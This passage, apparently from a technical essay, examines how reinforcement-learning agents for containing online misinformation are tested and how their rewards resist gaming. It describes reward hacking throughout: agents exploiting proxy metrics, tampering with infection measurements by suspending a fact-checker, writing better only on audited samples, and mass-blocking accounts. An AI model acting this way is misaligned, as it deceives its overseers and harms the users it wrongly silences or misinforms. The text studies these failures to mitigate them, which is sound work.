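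People with low and high exposure may also differ in ways nobody recorded. Randomising the treatment doesn't remove this problem, because exposure comes after the treatment and depends partly on what people choose to read.

### Predicting later outcomes from past experiments

A surrogate index combines several early measurements into a prediction of the later outcome. The analyst uses older data to learn how the outcome depends on the early measurements $S$ and on users' prior characteristics $X$. Writing that prediction as $\mu(S, X)$, the estimated effect in a new experiment is

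$$\text{average of } \mu(S,X) \text{ among treated users} - \text{average of } \mu(S,X) \text{ among untreated users}.$$

According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), predicting later outcomes from early measurements requires three assumptions. The new experiment must have a fair comparison group, the early measurements must capture the whole effect of the treatment, and the relationship between early and later outcomes must be the same in the old and new data. An index trained on data from the vaccine example without the agent would predict 200 × 0.10 + 800 × 0.02 = 36 refusals after the removals. The true number is 64, so the index would show a large improvement when the removals had caused harm.

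Platforms test such predictions against archives of past experiments. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 tests of changes to an industrial recommender. They scored a proxy by the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

$$\text{proxy quality} = \frac{\text{correlation of the true effects}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise} / \text{variance of the proxy's true effects}}}.$$

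The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has a correlation of 0.8 and a noise ratio of 3, while proxy B has a correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.2. B scores higher, at 0.46 to A's 0.40. In an experiment twelve times as large, both noise ratios fall to a twelfth and A scores higher, at 0.72 to B's 0.50.

On tests not used for fitting, a weighted combination of three metrics scored 0.302, and the best single metric scored 0.258. Under the paper's assumptions, a score of 0.302 means the proxy and the long-term outcome move in the same direction about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Many of the disagreements would involve changes with hardly any effect, but about 60 per cent agreement is still weak support for training an agent on the proxy.

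*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that, at Netflix, a surrogate index based on two weeks of data led to the same decision as two months of data in about 95 per cent of tests. That figure may overstate how useful the index is. Using the index, Netflix would have approved 65 per cent of the changes that the longer test supported, and 79 per cent of all its approvals would have been correct. If all three figures describe the same decisions, only about one change in ten deserved approval, and rejecting every change would have matched the longer test about 90 per cent of the time.

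An archive of past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. If the treated group happens to be more active, the proxy and the long-term outcome both rise, even if the treatment did nothing. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) examined 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the retailer Zalando. The apparent reward from one standard method of choosing proxies was 0.562 when the same customers were used to make the decision and measure its payoff, but 0.249 when separate random halves were used. A few experiments dominated the archive, so for a typical proxy it held only as much information as about ten experiments.

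*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, but named changes to content quality as an exception. Facebook, for example, weakened the ranking rules against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4 per cent more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. Containment agents make the opposite kind of change, so a useful agent could fail a short test.

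One participant in the workshop described how a proxy can fail once a team starts to optimize for it. In past experiments, activity after 7 days may predict activity after 60, but a team could raise 7-day activity by sending a notification every 7 days. The relationship would then no longer hold.

All these archives record outcomes such as continued use or revenue. To validate the infection rate this way, a platform would need experiments that also measure harm, for instance by surveying users about their beliefs or health decisions.

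### Randomised trials on connected users

A randomised trial can measure harm directly by comparing people whose feeds the agent manages with similar people whose feeds it does not. The comparison is difficult because people in the two groups talk to each other.

Suppose users repost an average of 10 false items a week. The agent directly prevents one repost per user. If the platform launched it for everyone, it would prevent a second, because users would see fewer false items from their friends. In a trial that randomly assigns half the users to the agent, about half of everyone's friends are treated, so both groups get about half of this indirect effect. Treated users make 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5 reposts, and untreated users make 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The measured difference is 1 repost per user, although a full launch would prevent 2.

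In *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Trencséni (2026) derived this pattern for posting in general and simulated it on networks of up to a billion users. On networks without very well-connected users, a trial measures about $1 - x$ of the full effect. Here $x$ is how strongly people's posting responds to their friends' posting, from 0 (no response) to 1 (posting would grow without limit). The trial therefore measures about half the effect when $x$ is 0.5 and a tenth when it is 0.9. Treating a larger share of users doesn't help. Neither does running the trial for longer, because the later indirect effects reach both groups alike and cancel out in the comparison.

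Spillover can also make an agent seem more effective than it is. If people who write false posts respond by targeting untreated users, reposts might fall to 8 in the treated group and rise to 12 in the untreated group. The trial would show a difference of 4, but the average across both groups would still be 10.

Assigning each cluster of connected users to a single group reduces the problem, because most of a person's friends are then in the same group as that person. In the example, if no friendships crossed between clusters, treated users would make 8 reposts and untreated users 10, which gives the correct answer. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video platform Kuaishou does this. The software combines follows, comments, likes, shares and messages into one network, then looks for clusters with few links between them. It also limits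 the size of each cluster, since one huge cluster would make the treated and untreated groups unequal.

How well this works depends on the network. In two of Trencséni's simulated networks, 83 and 90 per cent of friendships fell inside clusters of 1,000 users. In the two with very well-connected users, only 17 per cent did, so most of the spillover routes would remain. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) notes that it is hard to check how much bias is left on a live platform, because nobody knows the true effect of a full launch.

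Clusters also cost precision. A million users in 1,000 equal clusters provide only 1,000 separate assignments, and friends tend to resemble one another. If cluster membership explains 1 per cent of the variation in the outcome, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

$$1 + (1{,}000 - 1) \times 0.01 \approx 11.$$

The trial is then about as precise as one that assigned 91,000 people individually. In the earlier vaccination calculation, detecting a change of 0.05 percentage points took about 13 million people per group. With these clusters it would take about 143 million per group, or 286 million in total, which is more than Facebook's roughly 233 million US users. Min and colleagues recover some precision by using people's earlier behaviour to predict their outcomes, which removes variation unrelated to the treatment.

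### Checking the simulator

Most planners never reach a trial, so the evidence for them depends on how good the simulator is. Lomasto and colleagues tested their agent on a random network of 100 simulated users who follow a version of the linear threshold model. They tried thresholds of 0.27, 0.342 and 0.414, ran each setting 300 times, and counted how often the false story reached more than half the network.

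At the lowest threshold, the agent had to act every two steps to keep that frequency below 50 per cent on average. At the middle threshold, every five steps was enough, and at the highest the agent wasn't needed. Whether the agent is useful therefore depends on the threshold, which describes how gullible people are. Running the simulation 300 times reduces random error, but it doesn't show which threshold is realistic, or whether people follow such a rule at all.

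Language models can simulate users in more detail. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) tested these simulations against three surveys with 1,571 respondents in the United States and South Korea. They gave the models each respondent's demographic details, attitudes and social contacts, then asked whether that person would believe and share particular false claims.

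| | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between believing and sharing, across the surveys | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Share of variation that the profile explains | 4 to 23% | 58 to 87% |

The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers fairly well, but the simulated people were much too predictable. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models before calculating these figures, which may account for part of the gap because averaging removes random variation. Information about respondents' social contacts also helped to predict the answers of real people but made little or no difference for simulated ones, and averaging is a less convincing explanation for that result.

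Both errors matter for containment. In a simulator where nearly everyone who shares a claim believes it, correcting beliefs will seem to stop the sharing, but real people also share claims for amusement or to show which side they are on. A planner that chooses accounts by their network position needs simulated users whose contacts influence them.

Anthis and colleagues (2025) list recurring problems with simulated people, including too little diversity and answers that look accurate but don't reflect the social process behind them. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that language models generate social networks with a realistic structure but overestimate how much people connect with their political allies. A planner tested on such a network might wrongly predict that a rumour will stay on one side of the political divide.

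Huang and colleagues tried to make PolicySim's simulated users more realistic by training the underlying models on platform data. The models first learned to imitate recorded actions, then to prefer those actions to alternatives that an untrained model had suggested. Huang and colleagues report that PolicySim simulates platforms accurately. But matching past behaviour doesn't show that the models can predict how people would react to an intervention the platform has never tried. Repeating a real experiment in the simulator, such as the removal of reshares on Facebook, would be a more demanding check. If simulated opinions changed sharply when real ones showed no detectable change, the simulator would probably exaggerate the benefits of containment.

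### Auditing accuracy

When a language model writes correction notes, experts can check a sample of them for factual accuracy. The sample has to include drafts that the system rejected or deleted, as well as published notes. The table shows a hypothetical model before and after further training on raters' approval. Each version writes 1,000 notes, of which 118 are false.

| | Published | False notes among these | Not published | False notes among these |
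|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 110 (14%) |
| After | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 88 (13%) |

An audit of published notes alone would show that errors had risen from 4 to 10 per cent, but not whether the writer had become less accurate or its false notes had become more likely to be approved. The full sample shows that the second explanation is right, because the overall error rate is still 11.8 per cent. Before the extra training, 22 per cent of true notes and 7 per cent of false ones were published. Afterwards the figures were 31 and 25 per cent, so approval had become a much weaker sign of accuracy.

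The experts shouldn't know which notes won approval or which system wrote them, and they should judge separately whether a note is true and whether its source supports it. Choosing the sample at random after the notes are written prevents a model from performing better only on the notes that experts will check. Only the operator can supply drafts that its filters rejected, so an outside auditor needs the operator's cooperation to examine them.

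A sample of 400 notes with an error rate of 5 per cent gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. A sample this size is less useful for measuring rare errors. Even if the experts found no false notes among the 400, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75 per cent, or nearly four false notes a day for a writer that submits 500 a day. An audit also doesn't measure how many people a false note misled, or what happened to posts that the writer chose to skip.

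### A test plan for one agent

Suppose a platform has trained a recommender to show suspected false health posts to fewer people. It could run these tests in rough order of cost, and stop to fix the agent whenever one fails:

1. Train versions with different network sizes, training times and action budgets in the simulator. Record wrongly demoted posts and repeated exposures as well as the reward. This needs little more than computing time.
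2. Compare the agent's choices with those of the current, trusted ranking system, and have staff inspect the cases where the two differ most.
3. Repeat the simulations with other diffusion models and other assumptions about users, and check that the simulator can reproduce the result of a past experiment.
4. Use past experiments to check whether lower exposure went with better answers in later surveys, with exposure and survey answers taken from separate halves of the users.
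5. Ask two experts to judge 400 posts independently, drawn at random from those the agent demoted and those it left alone. At 15 minutes per post, this takes 200 hours of their time.
6. Run a trial that assigns whole clusters, and survey people about their beliefs and health decisions, including what they read on other sites. Keep a small group without the agent for at least a year after launch, because the early results may not last.

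## Designing rewards that are harder to game

A designer whose agent fails these tests can correct the reward, restrict the agent's actions, or change how long and how often it trains. Each remedy addresses a particular fault, and several do not fix other faults.

### Charging for the final outcome

R3 and R4 can favour letting a rumour spread until it stops, as in the earlier example where policy A ended quickly with an infection rate of 0.90 and policy B ended later with 0.40. The simplest repair to R3 is to subtract one point at the end for each misinformed account. In a network of 100 accounts, policy A then scores 0.8 − 90 = −89.2, and policy B scores 0.2 − 40 = −39.8. Finishing early adds less than one point, so it can never outweigh one more misinformed account. R4 needs a larger penalty per account because its existing penalties can add up to 10 over ten steps, but 10 points per account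 is enough.

The final penalty ranks policies correctly by infection rate, but it does little to help the agent find good ones. R0 also ranks policies correctly, yet the agent trained on it did worse than all the others on the Karate Club network.

### Guidance that cancels out

Reward shaping, which adds extra reward to help an agent learn, can easily change the goal. For example, if a designer added R1 to the final penalty, the agent would lose reward for every candidate node, including the ones it protects.

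Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising that state looks. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

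$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the designer also sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so this term adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best.

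In the six-account network, suppose the potential is minus the number of candidate nodes, $\gamma = 1$, and the basic reward is −1 for each newly misinformed account. The episode starts with two candidates, so the initial potential is −2. Informing C leaves one candidate, and informing B leaves two.

| First choice | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Return | Return without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
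| Inform C, then D | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Inform B, then E | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 | −2 |

Both returns rise by 2, so C is still better by one point, but the agent now learns this at step 1 instead of step 2. R1's information about risk now guides the agent but is no longer part of its goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward other than potential-based shaping can change the best policy in some environments. The boat that circled for points is the familiar example. With potential-based shaping, a boat could still earn a bonus on part of its loop, but as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, no policy can raise its total by looping.

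The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy depends on how episodes end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that when a time limit cuts an episode short, the potential of the last state stays in the total reward and can change which policy is best. A containment simulator with a step limit therefore has to set the potential to zero at the limit as well.

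Shaping can also slow learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is negative during an episode and zero at its end, so stepping into lava, which ends the episode, also earns a bonus. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping, while a step into lava earns 0.5. The shaping adds up to the same total over the episode either way, but an agent still in training may not have learned that. The candidate-node potential has the same flaw, because the last step of an episode earns one point for each remaining candidate, even if the rumour reaches all of them.

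Potential-based shaping can't fix errors in the reward it is added to. Even with perfect shaping, R4 would still rank policy A above policy B. Shaping helps with weak optimisation, so it makes sense only once the designer trusts the basic reward.

### Weighting exposures by harm

A harm-weighted reward replaces the count of accounts with predicted harm:

$$r_t = -\sum_i \hat n_{i,t}\,\hat e_i\, s_i.$$

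Here $\hat n_{i,t}$ is the predicted number of new exposures to item $i$ at step $t$, $\hat e_i$ is the predicted effect of one exposure, and $s_i$ is a severity that people have to choose. The survey method of Allen and colleagues could supply $\hat e_i$. This reward would have given an agent an incentive to act on the unflagged sceptical stories about vaccines.

The predictor is also a proxy, and a complicated one, so the agent may learn to exploit its mistakes. But counting accounts also relies on a prediction, that every exposure has the same effect, which designers already know is wrong. In the example of the actor and the bleach, the bleach rumour would do ten times as much harm, so a harm-weighted agent would choose correctly unless its predictor's estimate of that ratio were off by more than a factor of ten.

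Random errors mostly reduce the benefit. Suppose the errors vary as much as the true effects, and both follow bell curves. Posts that the predictor places two units above average will then actually be only one unit above average. The agent prevents half the extra harm it seems to prevent, but still more than if it chose posts without regard to effect.

When a learned predictor supplies the reward, its systematic errors are more dangerous than its random ones, especially if the agent controls the text being scored. A recommender that decides which posts to demote can't rewrite them, so it can only exploit the predictor's errors on existing posts. A language model trained to write corrections can try thousands of wordings until it finds one that the predictor overrates. This makes the predictor a much safer reward for the recommender than for the language model, although people who write false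 posts can also search for its errors.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's average squared error is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\varepsilon$. For example, an error of 20 per cent of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8. This guarantee holds only for the kind of behaviour on which the error was measured, so the learned reward needs new experiments once the agent causes new situations.

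The closest containment test is the simulated recommender of Pagan and colleagues, which reduced false items by penalising emotional tone instead of predicted harm. Penalising predicted harm would avoid using tone as a proxy for falsehood, but it would also penalise accurate stories that put people off a vaccine. Protecting those stories requires a separate rule.

### Limits instead of prices

One such rule is a limit on wrongly blocked speech. Write $M$ for the number of misinformed accounts and $W$ for the number of wrongly blocked ones. The constrained problem is

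$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[M] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[W] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the largest acceptable average. A fixed penalty minimises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[M + pW]$ instead, so the designer chooses the price $p$ and discovers the number of wrongful blocks afterwards. With a limit, the designer chooses the number and the training procedure finds the price.

A common procedure raises the penalty weight when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit. In an example with the four blocking policies described earlier, the limit is 50 accounts and the weight starts at 0.05. After each round, the weight rises by 0.0005 for each account above the limit or falls by 0.0005 for each account below it.

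1. At 0.05, the agent blocks everyone else, which wrongly blocks 600 accounts. That is 550 over the limit, so the price rises to 0.325.
2. The agent switches to targeted blocking, which wrongly blocks 20. That is 30 under the limit, so the price falls by 0.015 per round.
3. After nine such rounds, the price is below 0.2, and the agent switches to broad blocking, which wrongly blocks 340. The price jumps again.

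The agent blocks broadly in about one round in eleven. It averages close to 50 lost accounts per round, which satisfies the constraint, but 340 people lose their accounts each time it blocks broadly. A designer who finds that unacceptable should limit the number of lost accounts in each outbreak separately. Any limit from 20 to 339 would make targeted blocking the best policy.

Hard limits suit promises to users, such as a maximum error rate, because they still hold when rumours spread faster. With a fixed penalty, a faster rumour makes each block more valuable, so the agent blocks more people. Designers may want this in a real emergency, when a hard limit would restrict it.

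A limit on wrongful blocks also gives the agent no reason to stay well below it. An agent with 49 wrongful blocks left would use all of them to keep a rumour from reaching one account. Combining the limit with a small penalty for each wrongful block avoids this.

Both approaches need a count of wrongful blocks, which only audits can supply. If the audits miss half of them, a limit of 50 allows 100. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constrained training "simply shifts the difficulty" from choosing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. That shift may still be progress for speech, since people can argue about an acceptable number of wrongful blocks more easily than about how many misinformed accounts are as bad as one wrongful block.

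Containment researchers already use simpler limits, such as Su and colleagues' cap on how many links their agent may cut. These limits restrict how much the agent does, whether or not its actions are right.

### Staying near a base policy

Designers often know of a policy that works tolerably, such as the decisions of human moderators. Laidlaw and colleagues use it to restrain the agent. Their penalty compares occupancy measures, where a policy's occupancy measure $\mu$ is the share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. The agent maximises

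$$J_P(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right].$$

The penalty is small when the agent takes each action about as often as the moderators do. Suppose the moderators spend 1 per cent of their time on mass blocking. An agent that spends 2 per cent of its time on it has a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of 0.10, and one that spends 50 per cent has a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of 4.9.

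The reasoning behind the penalty is that a proxy correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour and may fail elsewhere. If $r$ is that correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J_T(\pi)-J_T(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_T} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_P(\pi)-J_P(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the agent that spends 2 per cent of its time on mass blocking has certainly improved the true reward if its proxy score rose by more than 0.06 standard deviations. The agent that spends half its time on mass blocking would need a rise of almost 3 standard deviations for the same certainty.

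The theorem applies only if the agent never does anything that the base policy never does. In the earlier example of moderators who blocked nobody or used targeted blocking, the correlation was 1, so the formula gives a penalty of zero, and only this condition rules out blocking everyone.

A penalty that compares only action probabilities is much easier to compute, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. A containment agent could do the same by reviewing posts too slowly. Suppose moderators have a 10 per cent chance of reviewing a given rumour each hour, and the agent has a 5 per cent chance. By the formula in Pan and colleagues' detector, which gives the squared Hellinger distance, the two differ by only 0.005 on a scale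 from 0 to 1. After a day, though, 8 per cent of rumours would still be waiting under the moderators and 29 per cent under the agent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement.

For a language model that writes one correction per post, the two comparisons are equivalent, because its correction doesn't affect which post comes next. The distinction matters for planners and for writers that act over many turns.

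Nobody can calculate the occupancy ratio directly in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. The more easily the network can do this, the more reward the agent loses. They tested the method in a pandemic simulator where the proxy leaves out political cost.

| Training | Median true reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy with no penalty | −29.57 |
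| Base policy, no further training | −12.26 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on action probabilities | −12.20 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on occupancy | −10.24 |
| True reward | −2.65 |

The occupancy penalty stopped the gaming but achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that was possible over the base policy. It did better in the diabetes simulator, where it achieved 86 per cent. (The best result in the pandemic came from a variant that replaces $\chi^2$ with another measure of difference, the KL divergence, and compares situations without actions.)

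These figures also somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose its strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. With the variant that did best, halving the strength from one setting lowered the median from −10.60 to −58.08, much worse than with no penalty. The $\chi^2$ version was less sensitive, with medians between −10.7 and −11.0 over a twentyfold range of strengths.

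### When the base policy is poor

A penalty for departing from the base policy also penalises good strategies that the base policy never tried. Suppose the base policy is that of moderators who rarely act. Compared with that policy, targeted blocking protects 300 more accounts from a rumour at a distance of 3 from the policy, and blocking everyone protects 390 more at a distance of 3.2. Targeted blocking scores better than the base policy only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 300/3 = 100, and better than blocking everyone only if the penalty is above 90/0.2 = 450, so no penalty makes it the best of the three.

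In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe base policy, one that gamed the reward and one trained on the true reward. They checked whether any strength of penalty for departing from the base policy would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. Across two kinds of policy, two measures of distance and ten training runs each, a suitable strength existed in only 42 of 160 cases. They scored finished policies and didn't train new ones with the penalty, so the test shows which policy the objective ranks highest, not what an agent would learn.

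A designer could update the base policy as the agent improves. In tests on language models, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that periodically replacing the base policy with the current model gave a significantly higher true reward than training in one stage. This is surprising because, in theory, several resets are equivalent to a single stage with a weaker penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) updated the base policy in a similar way while learning a reward from comparisons, and found no substantial benefit. Resets also remove some of the protection that the base policy provides. An agent allowed to double its mass blocking at each reset could go from 1 per cent to 64 per cent in six resets, so designers should test the agent before making it the new base policy.

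Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no base policy. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies with the agent's current estimate of rewards and discards the experience if learning from it lowered the score. In tests on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as training on the true reward.

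The method seems best suited to tampering. If suspending a fact-checker suddenly lowered the recorded infection rate, the agent's current estimate would assign no reward to the suspension, and the program could reject the experience. The method wouldn't help with a reward that has never penalized wrongful blocks, because the agent's estimate would contain the same mistake. It also needs some initial data without any gaming, and it made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

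### Repairing the reward with comparisons

People can often tell which of two outcomes is worse even when they can't write down a formula for it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such judgements to correct an existing reward, which takes less feedback than learning a new one from nothing. They call the method Preference-Based Reward Repair:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record episodes from this agent and from a reference policy, which plays the part of the base policy.
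3. Ask people which episode of each pair they prefer.
4. Fit a correction $g$, so that the new reward is the original proxy plus $g$.
5. Train a new agent on the corrected reward and repeat.

The fitting in step 4 assumes that people prefer the first episode with probability $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the corrected returns. With a 2-point lead, they choose it 88 per cent of the time. Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method favours corrections with two properties. They stay near zero where the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly. Where the proxy was wrong, they lower the return of the worse episode and leave the better one unchanged. The second property reflects the idea that a flawed reward usually scores some bad behaviour too highly.

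In the pandemic simulator, each round used 79 episodes from the agent and 79 from the reference policy, and compared each agent episode with each reference episode. At two minutes each, these 6,241 comparisons would take one person about 208 hours. But the comparisons cover only 158 episodes, so people who could rank or score whole episodes might need far fewer judgements. The other simulators used 361 or 1,521 comparisons per round.

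The repaired reward beat both the reference policy and the best version of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. It also did significantly better than each of four other ways of learning from comparisons in at least one round. Agents trained from scratch on the repaired reward performed almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The method also worked on a second flawed reward, which gave critical cases a twentieth of their proper weight.

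All the comparisons came from a program that had access to the true reward and made occasional random mistakes. Human reviewers would tire, disagree and overlook things. In a grid world, doubling the noise reduced performance. At that level, a pair previously labelled correctly 90 per cent of the time was labelled correctly only 75 per cent. The method also failed in the grid world when the initial reward was random, since it needs a proxy that is at least partly right.

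For containment, reviewers could compare two simulated outbreaks by how many accounts each one misinformed and wrongly blocked. In the earlier example with four blocking policies, suppose the proxy counts only misinformed accounts and the reference policy blocks nobody. In round one, the agent blocks everyone else. Reviewers who care equally about both kinds of harm prefer the reference policy, so the method lowers the reward for blocking everyone. In round two, the agent blocks broadly. Reviewers now prefer the agent's policy to the reference policy, and the proxy already ranks them in that order, so the method stops correcting the proxy. Broad blocking has a true penalty of 376, which is better than the 400 for blocking nobody but much worse than the 120 for targeted blocking.

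Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the same weakness in a toy problem. If targeted blocking had been the reference policy, the reviewers would have rejected broad blocking too. A real correction would also generalise between similar policies, which my four separate rows don't allow for. In the experiments, even a random reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one.

Reviewers' comparisons can reveal a harm that the designers overlooked, but only if reviewers can see it. They can't see, for example, whether a simulated user would have refused a vaccine. If reviewers favor corrections that merely sound accurate, the repaired reward will also favor those corrections.

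### Several rewards and shorter training

A designer who is unsure of the right reward can train the agent against several. Suppose the right penalty for each wrongful block could be 0.05 or 1. At 0.05, blocking everyone else has the smallest total penalty, 40, but at 1 its total rises to 610. Targeted blocking totals 101 at the lower setting and 120 at the higher. It has the lowest worst-case total of the four policies, so an agent that minimises the worst case would choose it.

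This caution can go too far. Penalties rise with the penalty weight, so the worst case is always the highest weight on the list. Adding a weight of 20 would give targeted blocking a penalty of 500, and the agent would block nobody.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train agents against the worst reward among all those with a given correlation to the proxy under the base policy. In the pandemic simulator and four other tasks, these agents had better worst-case scores than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, and similar scores on the true reward. The worst-case rewards also show a designer which flaws in the reward would do the most damage.

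Liu and colleagues found that the network that compares behaviours needs thorough training. In some tasks, the original version of the occupancy penalty let agents enter situations that the base policy never visited, and training the network for longer greatly reduced this. Keeping agents out of such situations also prevents mass blocking in the moderators' example, so a containment designer should check directly whether agents enter them.

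A simpler approach is to score the agent with an ensemble of learned rewards. On a chatbot task, Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble improved only a little on the base policy. The rewards in an ensemble can share a flaw. If they all ignore wrongful blocks, they will all give a high score to an agent that silences the network.

Stopping training early limits how far an agent can exploit the remaining flaws in its reward. In the blocking example, an agent whose training ends once it has learned targeted blocking does well even with a bad reward. The best evidence comes from the rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired. In the diabetes simulator, performance deteriorated when agents trained for much longer than they had during the repair. But in the pandemic simulator, longer training improved performance, so stopping early would have sacrificed performance. The researchers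 suggest training a new agent for about as long as the agents used in the repair. A designer also needs an independent measure of harm to know when to stop, and checks that are too far apart can miss the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found.

### Retraining as authors adapt

None of these methods keeps a proxy accurate once people start writing posts to get around it. In the earlier feed, the share of false posts shown rose from 25 to 57 per cent after authors rewrote their loud posts. A stronger penalty for loudness would not change this, because the agent was already hiding every loud post.

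The platform has to measure falsehood again. If experts checked 50 randomly chosen posts from such feeds each week, a rise in the share of false posts from 25 to 57 per cent would be obvious. The sample must come from what users see, because a sample of posts that the agent flagged would contain no calm ones. The platform can then use the results to retrain the classifier or change the reward. It should also show a random selection of the posts that the agent would normally hide, so that it can still learn what happens when people see them. That may be unacceptable for dangerous claims, for which surveys with a small number of informed participants are safer.

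Pagan and colleagues suggest automatically adjusting the weight of their penalty when misinformation surges, for example during an election. That could work for a surge of the usual emotional posts. If the surge consists of calm posts, the automatic adjustment would keep raising the penalty and push the feed further towards them.

### Matching remedies to failures

Researchers have tested penalties for final infection, limits on the number of actions and penalties for emotional posts in containment simulations. The experiments on occupancy penalties, reward repair and worst-case training used pandemics, traffic, diabetes treatment, grid worlds or chatbots. All these remedies depend on what the designer measures, so none will account for users who move to another site unless somebody collects data there.

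| Failure | Remedy | Tried on | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a rumour run its course pays | Charge for final infection | Simulated containment, as R0 | Feedback comes too late to learn from |
| Training misses good policies | Potential-based shaping | Navigation | It preserves any fault in the basic reward |
| The count ignores effect and severity | Predicted exposures times predicted harm | Simulated recommender, with emotional tone in place of harm | The predictor has systematic errors |
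| Wrongful blocks are too cheap | A limit, plus a modest price | Simulated containment, with limits on actions | Audits miss wrongful blocks |
| The agent does things for which the proxy is unreliable | Occupancy penalty | Pandemic, traffic, diabetes, grid world | The base policy is poor |
| Designers forgot a cost | Repair from comparisons | Pandemic, traffic, diabetes, grid world | Reviewers can't see the harm |
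| Designers are unsure of the reward | Training against the worst plausible reward | Pandemic, traffic, diabetes, grid world, chatbot | Every reward shares a blind spot, or the agent becomes too cautious |
| Gaming appears late in training | Early stopping | Diabetes | Nobody has an independent measure of harm |
| The agent tampers with its measurements | Rejecting suspicious experiences | Grid worlds, simulated robots | The initial data already contain the fault |
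| Authors adapt | Random fact-checks and retraining | Proposed for a simulated recommender, as an adjustable penalty | Authors change faster than the checks |
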